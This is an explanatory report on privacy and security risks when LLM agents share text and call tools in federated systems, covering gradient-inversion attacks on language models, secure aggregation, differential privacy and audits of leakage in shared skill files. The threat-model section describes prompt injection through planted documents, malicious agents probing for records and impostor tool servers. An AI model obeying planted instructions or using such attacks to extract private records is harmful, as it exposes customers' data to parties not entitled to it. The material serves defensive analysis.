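# Privacy and security risks when LLM agents exchange text and use tools in federated systems

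## What agents in a federated system exchange, and who can read it

In a federated system, separate parties cooperate while each keeps its raw data under its own control. Hospitals, for instance, can train a diagnostic model together without pooling their patients' files. Until recently, the parties mostly exchanged the numerical parameters of a machine-learning model. Many organisations now want to connect LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to plan tasks, call software tools and write messages on their owner's behalf. These agents exchange readable text, which can include private details such as a customer's name. A language model that reads the text may also follow instructions hidden in it. Most of the privacy and security problems of federated agents (LLM agents of different owners that cooperate, or learn from one another, without pooling their raw data)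 arise from these two facts.

### Federated learning in one round

Federated learning, the older form of cooperation, trains one shared model by combining updates that the participants, called clients, compute on data they keep. *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual round, in which a server broadcasts the current model to the clients. Each client trains it further on local data and sends back the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the changes into a new model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

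Let θ stand for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θₖ for the parameters of client k after local training, and Δₖ = θₖ − θ for the update that client k sends. If client k holds nₖ of the n training examples, the standard rule, federated averaging, gives the new parameters as

θ⁺ = θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Clients with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples therefore get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates to a parameter are +0.5, 0 and −0.1, the server changes it by 0.05 + 0 − 0.06 = −0.01.

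In federated learning, training examples stay with their owners, but the model updates sent to the server depend on those examples. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the examples from an update, in an attack called gradient inversion. The usual defences are secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output.

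### Three banks and their agents

*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the newer setting with banks whose agents verify customers' identity. Suppose there are three banks, A, B and C. Each bank's agent talks to applicants, uses one tool to read identity documents and another to search an official registry, and decides whether an application passes, fails or goes to a human reviewer. Customer records and conversation logs must not leave the bank.

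The banks can still learn from one another. Bank A has noticed that applications fail when the document and the registry transliterate a foreign name differently, and that normalising the spelling before the search prevents this. Bank B has found that three wrong one-time codes lock an applicant's account for 30 minutes, so an agent should hand the case on rather than retry.

An agent of this sort consists of a model that generates text, a prompt that holds the owner's standing instructions, a memory that keeps notes from earlier cases, and tools, which are outside programs the model can call. Definitions vary a little, and *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists a model, a role and a memory bank, while Yang, Kou and colleagues include tools, an evaluator that scores the agent's work, and a store of explicit rules and skills.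 At every step, the software around the model puts the relevant text into a single input, the model's context, which can contain the prompt, the conversation so far, notes from memory, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The model responds with a message or a tool call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In its vocabulary the bank's own application is the host, and a program that offers tools is a server. The Model Context Protocol specification sets out the steps of a call:

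1. The host's client component asks the server which tools it offers. Each tool has a name, usually a description in plain language, and a schema that states which arguments it accepts.
2. The host puts this information into the model's context.
3. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, for example a business licence number and the name of a company director.
4. The client sends the arguments to the server, which runs the search and returns a result.
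5. The result enters the context, and the model reads it before its next step.

Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. However, the server must receive the arguments of each tool call. The specification advises clients to show these arguments to the user before each call, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning the movement of private data to a party not entitled to it. One MCP feature copies arguments into message headers, and the specification tells developers to keep passwords and personal data out of it because network intermediaries can read the headers.

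Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the protocol standardises four objects: an agent card, which describes what an agent can do and how to reach it; a task, with its state and history; a message, made of text, files or structured data; and an artifact, which is the task's output. The Linux Foundation reported support from more than 150 organisations in the protocol's first year.

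A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. Bank A's agent can see bank B's agent card and the progress of the task, but not bank B's tools, memory, model or plan. This protects bank B, but it also prevents bank A from knowing where its own data goes next, because A2A agents often call MCP servers to do the work and, as Ghumare notes, A2A does not describe those calls.

### Learning from one another and working together

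"Federated" can mean either that the banks' agents learn from one another between cases or that they work on the same case while it is open.

Agents that learn from one another share text updates, which are summaries, prompts, insights or skill files that each agent distils from its private experience. *Federation over Text* follows almost the same steps as a round of federated learning. Each agent solves its own tasks, identifies which techniques were reusable, and uploads a written trace that explains when and how to apply them. A language model at the server groups related traces, merges them into a library of general insights and broadcasts the library to all agents. The problem statements and raw logs stay local. In the example, bank A would share its observation about transliterated names this way.

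*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has clients exchange changes to skill files, which are written procedures that an agent loads when needed. A bank's skill for checking a business licence might tell the agent to read the document, query the registry, check that both name the same legal representative, and escalate if they don't. After each task, the client uploads a patch with the full text of every file it wants to add or alter, a list of files to delete, the agent's score, and a one-sentence rationale. An agent at the server then rewrites the skills separately for each client. *FedSkillGit* (2026) has a similar design but borrows from version control, with clients sending commits that contain small revisions and supporting experience.

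Agents can also learn from each other without exchanging text. In *Fed-SE* (2025), clients fine-tune a model on records of their successful tasks and share the resulting weight changes, as in ordinary federated learning. This requires a model whose weights the clients can modify. Text updates also work when each client uses a different closed model, which is a large part of their appeal.

Joint work on a live task looks different. Suppose a company applies for an account at bank A, one of its owners is a customer of bank B, and its parent firm banks with C. The three agents exchange questions and answers until bank A can decide. Shi and colleagues call this arrangement a federated multi-agent system and contrast it with federated learning on three points:

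- **Purpose.** Federated learning aims at a shared model. The agents aim to complete a task together in real time.
- **Medium of exchange.** Information in federated learning passes indirectly, through model updates. Agents divide up tasks and talk to each other.
- **What must be protected.** Federated learning mainly protects training data. A system of agents has to protect privacy throughout the task and the conversation, as each new message is written.

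Giusti, Werner and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Federation of Agents*, defining their federation as coordination at run time, distinct from federated learning. Text updates fall between the two because they are used for learning but written in natural language. The data to protect is a store of past cases that the agent has already summarised. *Weaving in the Clouds* combines the two in the opposite way, joining agents from several organisations into one workflow but having them share adapter weights, which are small sets of parameters added to a model.

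Text sent during a live task can reach agents its sender did not intend. In the model of Shi and colleagues, an agent's answer depends on the task, its own prompt, the answers of the agents before it, and material retrieved from a shared database and the server's memory. Bank A's question to bank C can therefore repeat what bank B told bank A. Agents near the end of the chain see the most, and Shi and colleagues warn that a malicious agent might pose as the summariser for this reason.

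### What crosses the boundary

A semantic channel is any path on which agents pass meaning in natural language. Besides the sender, four kinds of party may be able to read the messages. The coordinator is the server that merges updates or directs a task. Peers are the other owners' agents. The tool provider runs the MCP server. The model provider runs the language model, if the agent's owner rents one instead of hosting its own. The table shows what each party can read in a typical design without extra encryption.

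| Item | Coordinator | Peers | Tool provider | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Each client's numbers, or only their sum under secure aggregation | The averaged model | Nothing | Nothing, if clients train on their own machines |
| Shared prompts | Full text | Original or merged text | Nothing | Full text, whenever an agent uses the prompt |
| Insights | Each client's uploaded trace | The merged library | Nothing | Text that the writing, merging or receiving model handles |
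| Skill files | Each client's patches | Merged or rewritten files | Nothing | Text that the writing, merging or receiving model handles |
| Messages | Full text if it relays or subscribes to them | The addressee, and anyone to whom the addressee repeats them | Nothing | Full text, at both ends |
| Tool descriptions | Full text if clients pool their knowledge of tools | Any client with permission to list the tools | Wrote them | Full text, as part of the context |
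| Call arguments | Nothing, unless it keeps the logs | Nothing, unless a peer runs the tool | Full text | Full text, because the model writes them |
| Tool outputs | Nothing, unless an agent repeats them | Nothing, unless an agent repeats them | Wrote them | Full text, as part of the context |

Every "nothing" in the tool provider's column is true only if agents leave that information out of their tool calls. An agent can copy anything in its context into a call's arguments, so a message from bank B reaches the registry's operator if bank A's agent quotes it in a search.

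The model provider is easy to overlook because it is not part of the federation. Bank A can keep its own prompts away from outside companies by running an open model on its own machines, but it cannot control which model bank B or the coordinator uses. Some content can bypass the model. Under a draft extension that the Model Context Protocol maintainers described in November 2026, a large file goes straight to its destination and the tool call carries only the file's metadata.

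Coordinators usually receive more information than peers do. When Yao and colleagues ran their method on 23 everyday office and research tasks, the server received traces totaling about 28,000 tokens (word fragments) and sent back a library of about 2,000. The merging rule determines how much of the original wording survives. Yang, Kou and colleagues describe FICAL, whose server simply joins the clients' notes on tools end to end, so every peer can read every note. Besides the skills, FederatedSkill's coordinator has information about which model and agent software each client runs, and it keeps a running memory of each client's recurring failures.

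The size of a message is a poor guide to how much it exposes. Yang, Kou and colleagues put the weight updates of *Fed-SE* at about 76 MB per round and the patches of FederatedSkill at 99 to 281 KB for a complete run on one family of tasks. The patches are hundreds of times smaller, but anyone who receives one can read it.

It is less clear that live conversations have a coordinator. The orchestrator in Giusti and colleagues' system subscribes to the channels on which agents exchange drafts, so it could in principle perform central inspection, in which one party reads all traffic to filter or block it. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose owners recognise no common authority. In that setting, no single party sees the whole dialogue once information crosses an organisational border. Banks A, B and C would probably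 be in this position, since a company that could read all their agents' messages would hold much of the information the banks may not share.

### Who might attack

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. This could be the coordinator of the banks' insight library, bank C, or a registry operator that logs every name the agents search for. Because such a party follows the protocol, its partners may have nothing to detect. The table above roughly lists what it can learn from.

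A malicious participant also departs from the protocol. Bank C's agent might ask questions designed to draw out records, or upload a skill file that makes the other agents behave badly. Ko and colleagues' default threat is a single malicious agent that sees every message the agreed policy allows it to see. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that state a legitimate purpose to gain access and then probe for sensitive information, and impostors that take names close to trusted ones, such as a tool server called "mcp-github" in place of "github-mcp". Tool providers can misbehave too. An MCP tool may be labelled read-only, but the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that such labels are hints, and that clients must distrust them unless they trust the server.

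An outsider who only plants content has no account, agent or role in the federation. An applicant to bank A could upload a document containing a sentence addressed to the bank's agent, or someone could edit a web page that the agent is likely to consult. If the model obeys the planted text, the attack is a prompt injection. The outsider cannot read the traffic between the banks, so to steal data this way, they have to get one of the agents to send it out.

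## How leakage from text differs from leakage from gradients

Weight updates and text updates can both expose the private data used to produce them. Anyone who receives a text update can read it, but an attacker has to reconstruct training text from the numbers in a weight update. Recent attacks do this well when the update covers a small amount of data. Engineers can make reconstruction harder with secure aggregation and differential privacy, but both methods rely on numerical operations that cannot be applied directly to sentences.

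### Recovering an input from a gradient

A gradient gives, for each parameter of a model, the rate at which the loss (a measure of the model's mistakes) changes as that parameter changes. A client that takes one training step changes its parameters by −η times the gradient, where η is the step size. The server usually knows η, so it can calculate the gradient from the client's update.

Consider a layer with two inputs and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a bias. Let e be the error at the output, meaning the derivative of the loss L with respect to y. The chain rule gives

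∂L/∂w₁ = e · x₁,  ∂L/∂w₂ = e · x₂,  ∂L/∂b = e

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error itself. If the input is (2, 5) and the error is 0.3, the client sends a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.3. Dividing 0.6 and 1.5 by 0.3 gives 2 and 5, the exact input. In a language model, a layer's inputs can be embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for tokens. An attacker who recovers an embedding can look up its token in the model's embedding table.

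Clients normally train on a batch of examples and send the sum or average of their gradients. Suppose the batch also contains the input (4, 1) with an error of 0.1. Its weight gradient is (0.4, 0.1), so the sums are (1.0, 1.6) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. The same division now gives (2.5, 4), which is an average of the two inputs weighted three to one by their errors. Many other pairs of examples would produce the same three sums.

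A layer with many outputs gives an attacker more information because it has one weight gradient per output, each a different combination of the same inputs. If the embeddings have three dimensions and the batch contains two tokens, all the weight gradients lie in one plane. The two tokens' embeddings also lie in that plane, but almost all other words' embeddings lie outside it, so the attacker can test each word in the vocabulary. Once the batch holds as many tokens as the embeddings have dimensions, the gradients can fill the whole space and every word passes the test. That limit is 768 tokens for the small model Pythia-160M and 4,096 for GPT-J-6B. Petrov and colleagues used this test in their 2024 attack, DAGER, and much of the later work tries to overcome its limits.

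### What attacks on language models recover

Most of the attacks from 2026 assume an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's gradient for one batch. Researchers often score the reconstructed text with ROUGE-1, which measures its single-token overlap with the original, or ROUGE-L, which also accounts for token order. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 on either.

*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, reran DAGER on 11 undefended models with batches of eight. ROUGE-1 was between 96 and 100 on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B across six datasets. Llama-2-13B gave lower scores on several datasets, but the other results suggest that size alone does not protect a model with billions of parameters.

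Longer texts and larger batches are harder to recover because the gradients of more tokens mix. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) narrows the vocabulary to plausible tokens, assembles these into candidate sentences, and searches for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one. On film reviews of up to 512 tokens in batches of 16, it reached a ROUGE-L of 76 against GPT-J-6B, compared with 32 for DAGER. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and from clients that took several training steps before sending an update.

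*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test for each word with a gradual search. The search starts from random embeddings and adjusts them until they lie as close as possible to the space that the gradients span, in 15 layers at once. It tolerates rounding errors that make DAGER fail. When clients stored gradients at lower numerical precision, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score on Gemma-3-4B-IT fell only from 99 to 95, while DAGER recovered nothing.

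Sending only adapter weights doesn't remove the risk either. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered tokens from the adapter gradients of BERT and RoBERTa, two older text-classification models, even when the adapters had a rank (internal width) of only 4.

A server that breaks the protocol can make the simple division work on a whole batch. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) let a malicious server insert an extra layer with 1,000 outputs just after the token embeddings. Each output responds only to inputs above its own threshold. By subtracting the gradients of neighbouring outputs, the server isolates the tokens that fall between two thresholds. If only one token falls there, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient returns its embedding. If several do, the result is a weighted average of their embeddings, as with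 (2.5, 4) above.

The attack recovered 31% to 44% of sentences exactly, but the conditions were favourable to the attacker. The model had 13.4 million parameters, and the text came in windows of 32 tokens. The clients used no defences and did not check the model they received, although the extra layer made it about 1.4% larger. Parampottupadam and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for undefended systems.

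### One client attacking another

A client receives only the averaged update, which should make it a weaker attacker than the server. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, found that it can still recover complete sentences. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round to obtain the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution. What remains is the average gradient of the other clients. The attack then proceeds as follows:

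1. List the tokens that occurred. In models with separate tables for input and output tokens, the gradient of the input table is non-zero only in the rows of tokens in the training text.
2. Combine these tokens into candidate sentences, favouring those that are fluent and agree with the gradient of the output layer.
3. Compute the gradient that each candidate would have produced. Accept the candidate if this gradient appears in the average at a consistent scale for several of its words.
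4. Subtract the gradients of all accepted sentences from the average, and repeat until no new sentence turns up.

In a test on Pythia-160M, the average covered four clients with 32 sentences each, or 2,048 tokens, well above DAGER's limit of 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Repeated subtraction brought the total to 100, with no false ones. The attack also reproduced names, telephone numbers and a street address from a similar batch of emails by employees of the energy company Enron.

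The method works best on models whose layers have a particular parallel structure, such as Pythia and GPT-J. On GPT-2, which lacks this structure, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across several tests, and 38 of them were correct. Longer sequences also caused false matches on Pythia, and recovery approached zero as the average covered more text. A bank that trains on thousands of long conversations per round would therefore be much harder to attack this way than the clients in these tests.

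| Attack | Attacker | Model | Data behind the gradient | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER, rerun in *AEGIS* | Curious server | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 8 sequences | ROUGE-1 of 96 to 100 |
| Li and Li | Curious server | GPT-J-6B | 4, 8 or 16 film reviews | ROUGE-L of 89, 74 or 76 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Curious server | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 1 or 8 sequences of 16 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 99 or 92 |
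| Parampottupadam and colleagues | Malicious server | GPT-2-style model, 13.4 million parameters | 64 to 256 sequences of 32 tokens | 31% to 44% of sentences exact |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Curious client | Pythia-160M | 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens from four clients | 78% of sentences exact |

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Bonawitz and colleagues published the standard version of secure aggregation in 2017. It relies on random masks that cancel when the server adds up the clients' updates.

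Suppose banks A, B and C want to add the numbers 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of banks secretly agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 10, A and C on 3, and B and C on 6. The banks then send:

- A: 4 + 10 + 3 = 17
- B: 7 − 10 + 6 = 3
- C: 1 − 3 − 6 = −8

The server adds 17, 3 and −8 and gets 12, which is the right total, but the three numbers it received look random. Real protocols mask every parameter this way, with much larger masks and extra steps for clients that drop out.

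The server no longer has the individual gradients that most of the attacks above start from. However, Shrikanth and colleagues' attack needs only the average, which secure aggregation still delivers to everyone. Banks can also collude. If A and B pool their numbers, they can subtract 4 and 7 from the total and learn C's number.

Differential privacy limits what the output itself can reveal, whoever sees it. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

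Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In federated learning, M is the procedure that turns a client's data into its updates, and Pr is the probability over M's random choices. ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probability of an output, and smaller values protect better. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. For example, suppose δ is negligible and an output has a 10% probability without a certain customer's record. With the record, the probability is at most about 11% for ε = 0.1 and 27% for ε = 1. For ε = 5, the formula allows any probability up to 100%. Privacy loss adds up over rounds, so ten rounds with ε = 0.1 each can total ε = 1.

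To apply this to gradients, the client first clips each example's gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit is 1, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, whatever the example contains. The client then adds enough random noise to the sum to hide a change of that size. More noise gives a smaller ε but a less useful update.

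Published tests of the 2026 attacks mostly add noise without the rest of the differentially private training procedure. Without a limit on each record's contribution, noise does not guarantee any particular ε. Kalikman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every gradient element, and ROUGE-1 fell from 99 to 71 for a single sequence and from 92 to 19 for eight. In their experiments, the model's accuracy hardly suffered until the noise exceeded 0.01, so a defender could probably add more noise than they tested against the attack. In Shrikanth and colleagues' experiments, every tested amount of noise reduced exact recovery to zero, while clipping alone made no difference. Li and Li leave a full test of differentially private training to future work.

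### One notation for weights and text

In *Federated Agent Optimization*, published in October 2026, Yang and colleagues describe weight updates and text updates in the same terms. In each round, client k sends a typed update with five blocks:

Δₖ = (policy, memory, tools, reward, structured knowledge)

The policy block changes how the agent chooses its actions, through new weights or prompts. The reward block changes how the client's evaluator scores the agent's work. Structured knowledge covers explicit rules, skills and concept definitions. Each block holds a list of numbers, text, or a structure such as a graph, and clients can leave blocks empty. Nothing outside the five blocks may leave the client.

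Ordinary federated learning is the special case in which a client sends only a weight change, which goes in the policy block. Bank A's observation about transliterated names would go into the memory block, and bank B's rule about locked accounts would go into structured knowledge.

The table lists the main leakage channels that Yang and colleagues identify for each block. The last column shows whether a coordinator could combine the contributions by adding numbers, which determines whether secure aggregation can help.

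| Block | What clients share | Main leakage channels | Can the coordinator just add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Weights or gradients; prompts | Gradient inversion; private examples kept in prompts | Weights yes, written prompts no |
| Memory | Insights and workflows | Private content quoted in the text | No |
| Tools | Documentation; usage statistics | Structure of internal systems; arguments of calls | Statistics yes, documentation no |
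| Reward | Parameters of evaluators; scores | Labels and outcomes of individual cases | Yes |
| Structured knowledge | Embeddings of entities and relations; rules; skill patches | Which entities a client knows and how they relate; business processes | Embeddings yes, rules and skills no |

A client can therefore leak private information without quoting its records. If bank A shares an embedding for a certain company, its peers can infer that the company is in bank A's records. A skill file with no customer data can still show competitors how the bank screens applicants.

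Yang and colleagues offer two ways to measure the leakage. One is a differential privacy guarantee, the smallest ε that holds for everything a client uploads over all rounds. The other is the advantage of the best attack:

advantage = Pr[hit with the uploads] − Pr[hit without them]

The attacker's advantage is the success rate with access to the uploads minus the success rate without it, using the best attack available in each case under a stated threat model. An attack succeeds if it produces something similar enough to at least one private record, according to a chosen measure and cut-off. Suppose an attacker wants to reconstruct a rejected application. If the attacker succeeds 20% of the time using public registers and guesswork, and bank A's uploads raise this to 65%, the advantage is 0.45. Subtracting the baseline matters because a good guesser can produce plausible names and phrases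 without any leak.

In differential privacy, a small ε limits every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. But most text updates have no finite ε. If removing one customer's record would certainly change the agent's summary, the probability of the original summary drops from 1 to 0, and no finite ε allows that drop unless δ is 1.

An auditor can measure an attacker's advantage for any text, but may underestimate it because they can only try known attacks. The definition of a hit is also coarse, since recovering one record counts the same as recovering a thousand. A strict cut-off may miss a paraphrase that reveals a customer's secret.

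Averages can also hide high leakage at one client. One version of Yang and colleagues' optimisation problem uses the mean leakage over all clients, so advantages of 0, 0 and 0.6 at the three banks count as 0.2. Another version sets a separate limit for each client, which would suit the banks better because low leakage at bank A does not protect bank C's customers.

### Is readable text more revealing?

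Yang and colleagues argue that agents have a wider leakage surface than federated learning because text can reveal a record word for word, while an attacker must invert a weight update to recover one. Text can clearly do this. If bank A's model had written its insight as "Olena Marchenko's application failed because the registry spells her name Elena", every recipient would learn the customer's name and that she had applied. They would need no technical skill or access to the model, and a copy of the message would be just as revealing years later.

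However, inverting gradients is a smaller obstacle than this argument implies. On a single GPU, Shrikanth and colleagues' attack took about a minute or less to recover at least 90% of the sentences from four clients with eight short sentences each. With 16 longer sentences per client, it took 11 to 19 minutes and recovered at least 84%.

Some information can be read from gradients without inverting them. In the test with 128 sentences, the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient identified 866 of the 921 distinct tokens, with no false positives. This could reveal that a hospital's training data mentions a rare disease, although it doesn't amount to a list of names, because tokens are often only pieces of words.

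Text also has a privacy advantage over gradients, because an agent can leave out private details. For example, it can write "normalise the spelling of names before searching the registry" without naming any customer. A client cannot choose to omit the names from a gradient, since every example in a batch contributes to it unless the example's error is zero. Whether an agent leaves out private details depends on the model, its instructions and any checks on the text.

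Attackers can also be more confident in what they recover from a gradient, because they can compute the gradient of a candidate sentence and check whether it matches the one they observed. A name in a text update may be a real customer's, or the model that wrote the summary may have made it up, and the recipient often has no way to check.

Text is easier to exploit than gradients, and agents that share text alongside weights can leak data through both. But a typical text update doesn't necessarily reveal more than a typical weight update. Only measurements can show whether it does, and researchers have begun to audit shared summaries and skills to find out.

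### Why the protections do not carry over

Secure aggregation works because a server can add masked numbers without access to the original values, but texts cannot be merged by addition. Suppose bank A writes that agents should normalise names before a registry search, while bank B writes that searches fail on accented letters. Merging these insights requires recognising that they concern the same problem. The language model that merges them must therefore read both texts unmasked, because masking them the way the banks mask numbers would turn them into gibberish.

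Hiding the contributions would also make them harder to check. A shared tool description is an instruction to every agent that reads it, so a coordinator has good reason to look for malicious descriptions before passing them on. Secure aggregation makes weight updates harder to check too, but the problem is more serious for text because the receiving agents may act on a harmful sentence immediately.

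Differential privacy is harder to apply to text than to gradients because a sentence has no natural limit on the influence of one record. Clipping caps the length of a gradient even for an unusual customer, but a summary capped at 20 words can still contain a name and an account number. One striking case can change the whole summary, or cause the agent to write one where it would otherwise have written nothing. Noise is also harder to add to text, because a random change to a word can reverse the meaning of an instruction, whereas a slightly altered weight usually works almost as well. Some methods generate text with a differential privacy guarantee by randomising the generation itself, but Yang and colleagues know of no use of them for agent memory.

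Even perfect privacy protection for each record would leave some secrets exposed. Suppose bank A sends every company less than two years old with a foreign director to a human reviewer. Thousands of cases follow this rule, so removing any one of them wouldn't change it, and the bank could publish the rule without violating differential privacy. Competitors might want the rule, and fraudsters could use it to avoid review. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract business rule can be a trade secret. Weight updates can also reveal such a rule, since a model can learn it from the data, but competitors and fraudsters could use a written rule directly.

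### Success counts as an exception

Some knowledge about tools consists of numbers, and the older protections work on these. For each tool and each purpose, a client can count its calls, N, and the successful ones, N⁺. The coordinator needs only the overall success rate:

success rate = ΣN⁺ / ΣN

Suppose the banks pool their results from using a registry search. Bank A made 40 calls with 30 successes, bank B made 100 with 90, and bank C made 60 with 30. The totals are 150 successes in 200 calls, or 75%. Secure aggregation can give the coordinator both totals without revealing that half of bank C's searches failed.

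The banks can also apply differential privacy to the counts. One more call changes each count by at most 1, so they know how much noise they need to hide it. To protect a whole case, they would have to cap the number of calls each case can contribute.

The banks should agree beforehand on a fixed list of purpose labels. If each bank invents its own, a label such as "check sanctions against Kestrel Shipping" gives away the secret by itself. It also helps if several banks use each tool, because the total for a tool that only bank C uses is bank C's own count. Documentation is still text, so it has all the problems described above.

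### Sharing only patterns with enough support

For the text that remains, Yang and colleagues propose a support threshold. Before sharing a pattern z, the client counts how many items in its private data show it. If the count is at least n_min, the client removes identifiers or adds noise and then shares the pattern. Otherwise it shares nothing. With n_min set to five, bank A could share its advice on transliterated names after 12 such failures, but not a lesson from a single unusual application.

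This is a sensible filter against the most obvious leaks, because a pattern that fits only one case is likely to describe a particular person. But it has several gaps.

The rule counts items of evidence, and several items can come from the same customer. One company that applies six times could meet a threshold of five on its own. Counting distinct customers would fix this if the bank can recognise the same customer across applications.

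Even when many cases support a pattern, the wording can reveal one of them. Bank A's 12 failures support the general advice, but the model may illustrate it with one customer's name. A strict count would catch this, because only one case matches the full sentence, including the name. A language model that checks whether each case fits the general idea could approve all 12. Protecting the customer then depends on removing identifiers, which may miss indirect clues such as a rare job in a small town.

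The sender counts the supporting cases, and the other banks cannot verify the count without seeing those private cases. A careless bank mainly endangers its own customers, but a malicious one can claim ample support for a harmful instruction. The threshold therefore does not protect recipients from bad advice.

Publishing a pattern can reveal a case. If the threshold for publication is five matching cases and a peer knows of four, the peer can infer that at least one more exists. Adding random noise to the count would make this inference less certain, but it would not protect information in the pattern's wording.

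Patterns that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined, which is known as compositional leakage. Suppose bank A reports that all its shipping clients needed a second ownership check, and that all its clients with a Maltese director had expired documents. Each pattern may cover many clients, but if only one client belongs to both groups, a peer who knows of that client learns both facts about it.

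The threshold does not protect trade secrets and tends to let them through, because a rule that bank A applies to every applicant has the most supporting cases. It also blocks lessons from rare events, such as a new kind of fraud, which the other banks may need most. Under a threshold of five, three banks with two matching cases each would share nothing, although they have six cases between them. They could add their counts securely, but only if they had already agreed on how to describe the pattern.

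Yang and colleagues presented the threshold as part of a framework and did not test it. They also reviewed five methods for sharing text or rules between agents and found that none used a formal privacy mechanism. The designers of two of the five had checked their uploads with reconstruction attacks.

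## Audits of shared summaries and skills

When an agent writes a lesson for other owners' agents, its owner relies on it to leave out private details. A few research groups have checked how well this works by comparing the shared text with the private record it came from. In the most detailed audit, about one sensitive detail in twenty remained in the shared text, compared with about half in an ordinary summary. However, the tests were small and used public benchmark tasks with little real personal data, and the attackers only read what they received.

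### The case for sharing text

The first argument for sharing text is that raw records stay with their owner. Yang, Yao and colleagues, who designed FederatedSkill, describe this as privacy "by construction". They add that the text is small, at about 3.5 MB for all 20 task families in their benchmark, and that a person can review it, unlike a gradient. Yao, Rabbani and colleagues likewise point out that clients of Federation over Text can inspect and control what they share.

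However, the designers of *FedSkillGit* warn that a skill file can still contain a client's own operations, entities and details of its systems.

Human review could catch such details, but none of these groups tested it, and it could require a lot of reading. Federation over Text produced about 1,200 tokens of traces per task. At that rate, a bank that handled 500 applications a day and shared a lesson from each would have to read about 600,000 tokens daily, the length of several novels.

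### How FederatedSkill turns a record into a skill

Suppose bank A's agent has just finished checking a business licence. FederatedSkill then produces a patch as follows:

1. The client's software shortens the record. It keeps the first step and the most recent ones, and cuts off long tool outputs.
2. The model that did the task receives the shortened record, the current skill library and the outcome, including the agent's final message and any tests it failed.
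3. In a single call, the model writes the patch. Its instructions tell it to write reusable procedures and to omit task-specific values, identifiers and one-off outputs.
4. The software checks the file paths in the patch so that it cannot touch files outside the library. The design includes no further check of the text for private content.

The server's agent first reads all the patches and updates a table with a row for each kind of task and a column for each client. Each cell records whether the client can do the task, is just learning it, has a broken skill or has none. The agent then edits each client's library in turn, with access to every patch and every other client's library. Its instructions are to apply a fully successful patch whole instead of rewriting it, so a client's own wording can reach the merged library unchanged.

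In the experiments, the server sometimes kept task-specific details that clients had written into shared rules and files. In a production-planning task, one client wrote a rule that subtracted the demand in "Week 4", which was specific to the task it had just done. The server kept the rule, and the client replaced "Week 4" with "first period" only two rounds later. In another family of tasks, a client wrote a file listing the field names used for retail categories, departments, assets and schools, and the server copied it to a second client. Neither detail was secret, but in a real federation the recipients of a file like the second one would learn what kinds of records its author had handled.

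### The audit of 1,123 sensitive details

Yang, Yao and colleagues audited 54 task records from a run in which three clients used the same model, GLM-5. The records covered six task families, all three clients and three rounds. A language model listed the entities in each record, such as people's names, file paths and prices, and labelled each one as sensitive, necessary for the task or neutral. The audit covered only the 1,123 entities labelled sensitive, about 21 per record.

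The sensitive entity leakage rate is the share of these entities that a given text reveals:

leakage rate = sensitive entities revealed by the text / all sensitive entities in the record

An entity counted as leaked if the text contained it verbatim, or if two language models from different providers both judged that the text revealed it. The table shows counts calculated from the published rates.

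| Text examined | Leakage rate | Entities, out of 1,123 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 100% | 1,123 |
| Naive summary | 52.0% | 584 |
| Public task description | 22.53% | 253 |
| Outgoing patch | 5.08% | 57 |
| Cumulative library after the last round | 3.12% | 35 |
| Merged update | 0.09% | 1 |
| Patch from an unrelated family of tasks | 0.09% | 1 |

The 5% leak rate amounts to 57 leaks in 54 patches, or about one per patch. Yang, Yao and colleagues do not report how the leaks were distributed across patches. If they were distributed at random, about 35 of the 54 patches would contain at least one. They were probably more clustered than that, in which case fewer patches would contain leaks, but each of those would contain more on average.

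Leakage through the patches also depended on the kind of detail. No file names, bank accounts, dates or prices leaked, but 12.1% of "magic numbers", the constants that a task depends on, did. Yang, Yao and colleagues regard these constants as less critical, but a bank might consider one sensitive if it were the amount above which applications go to a human reviewer.

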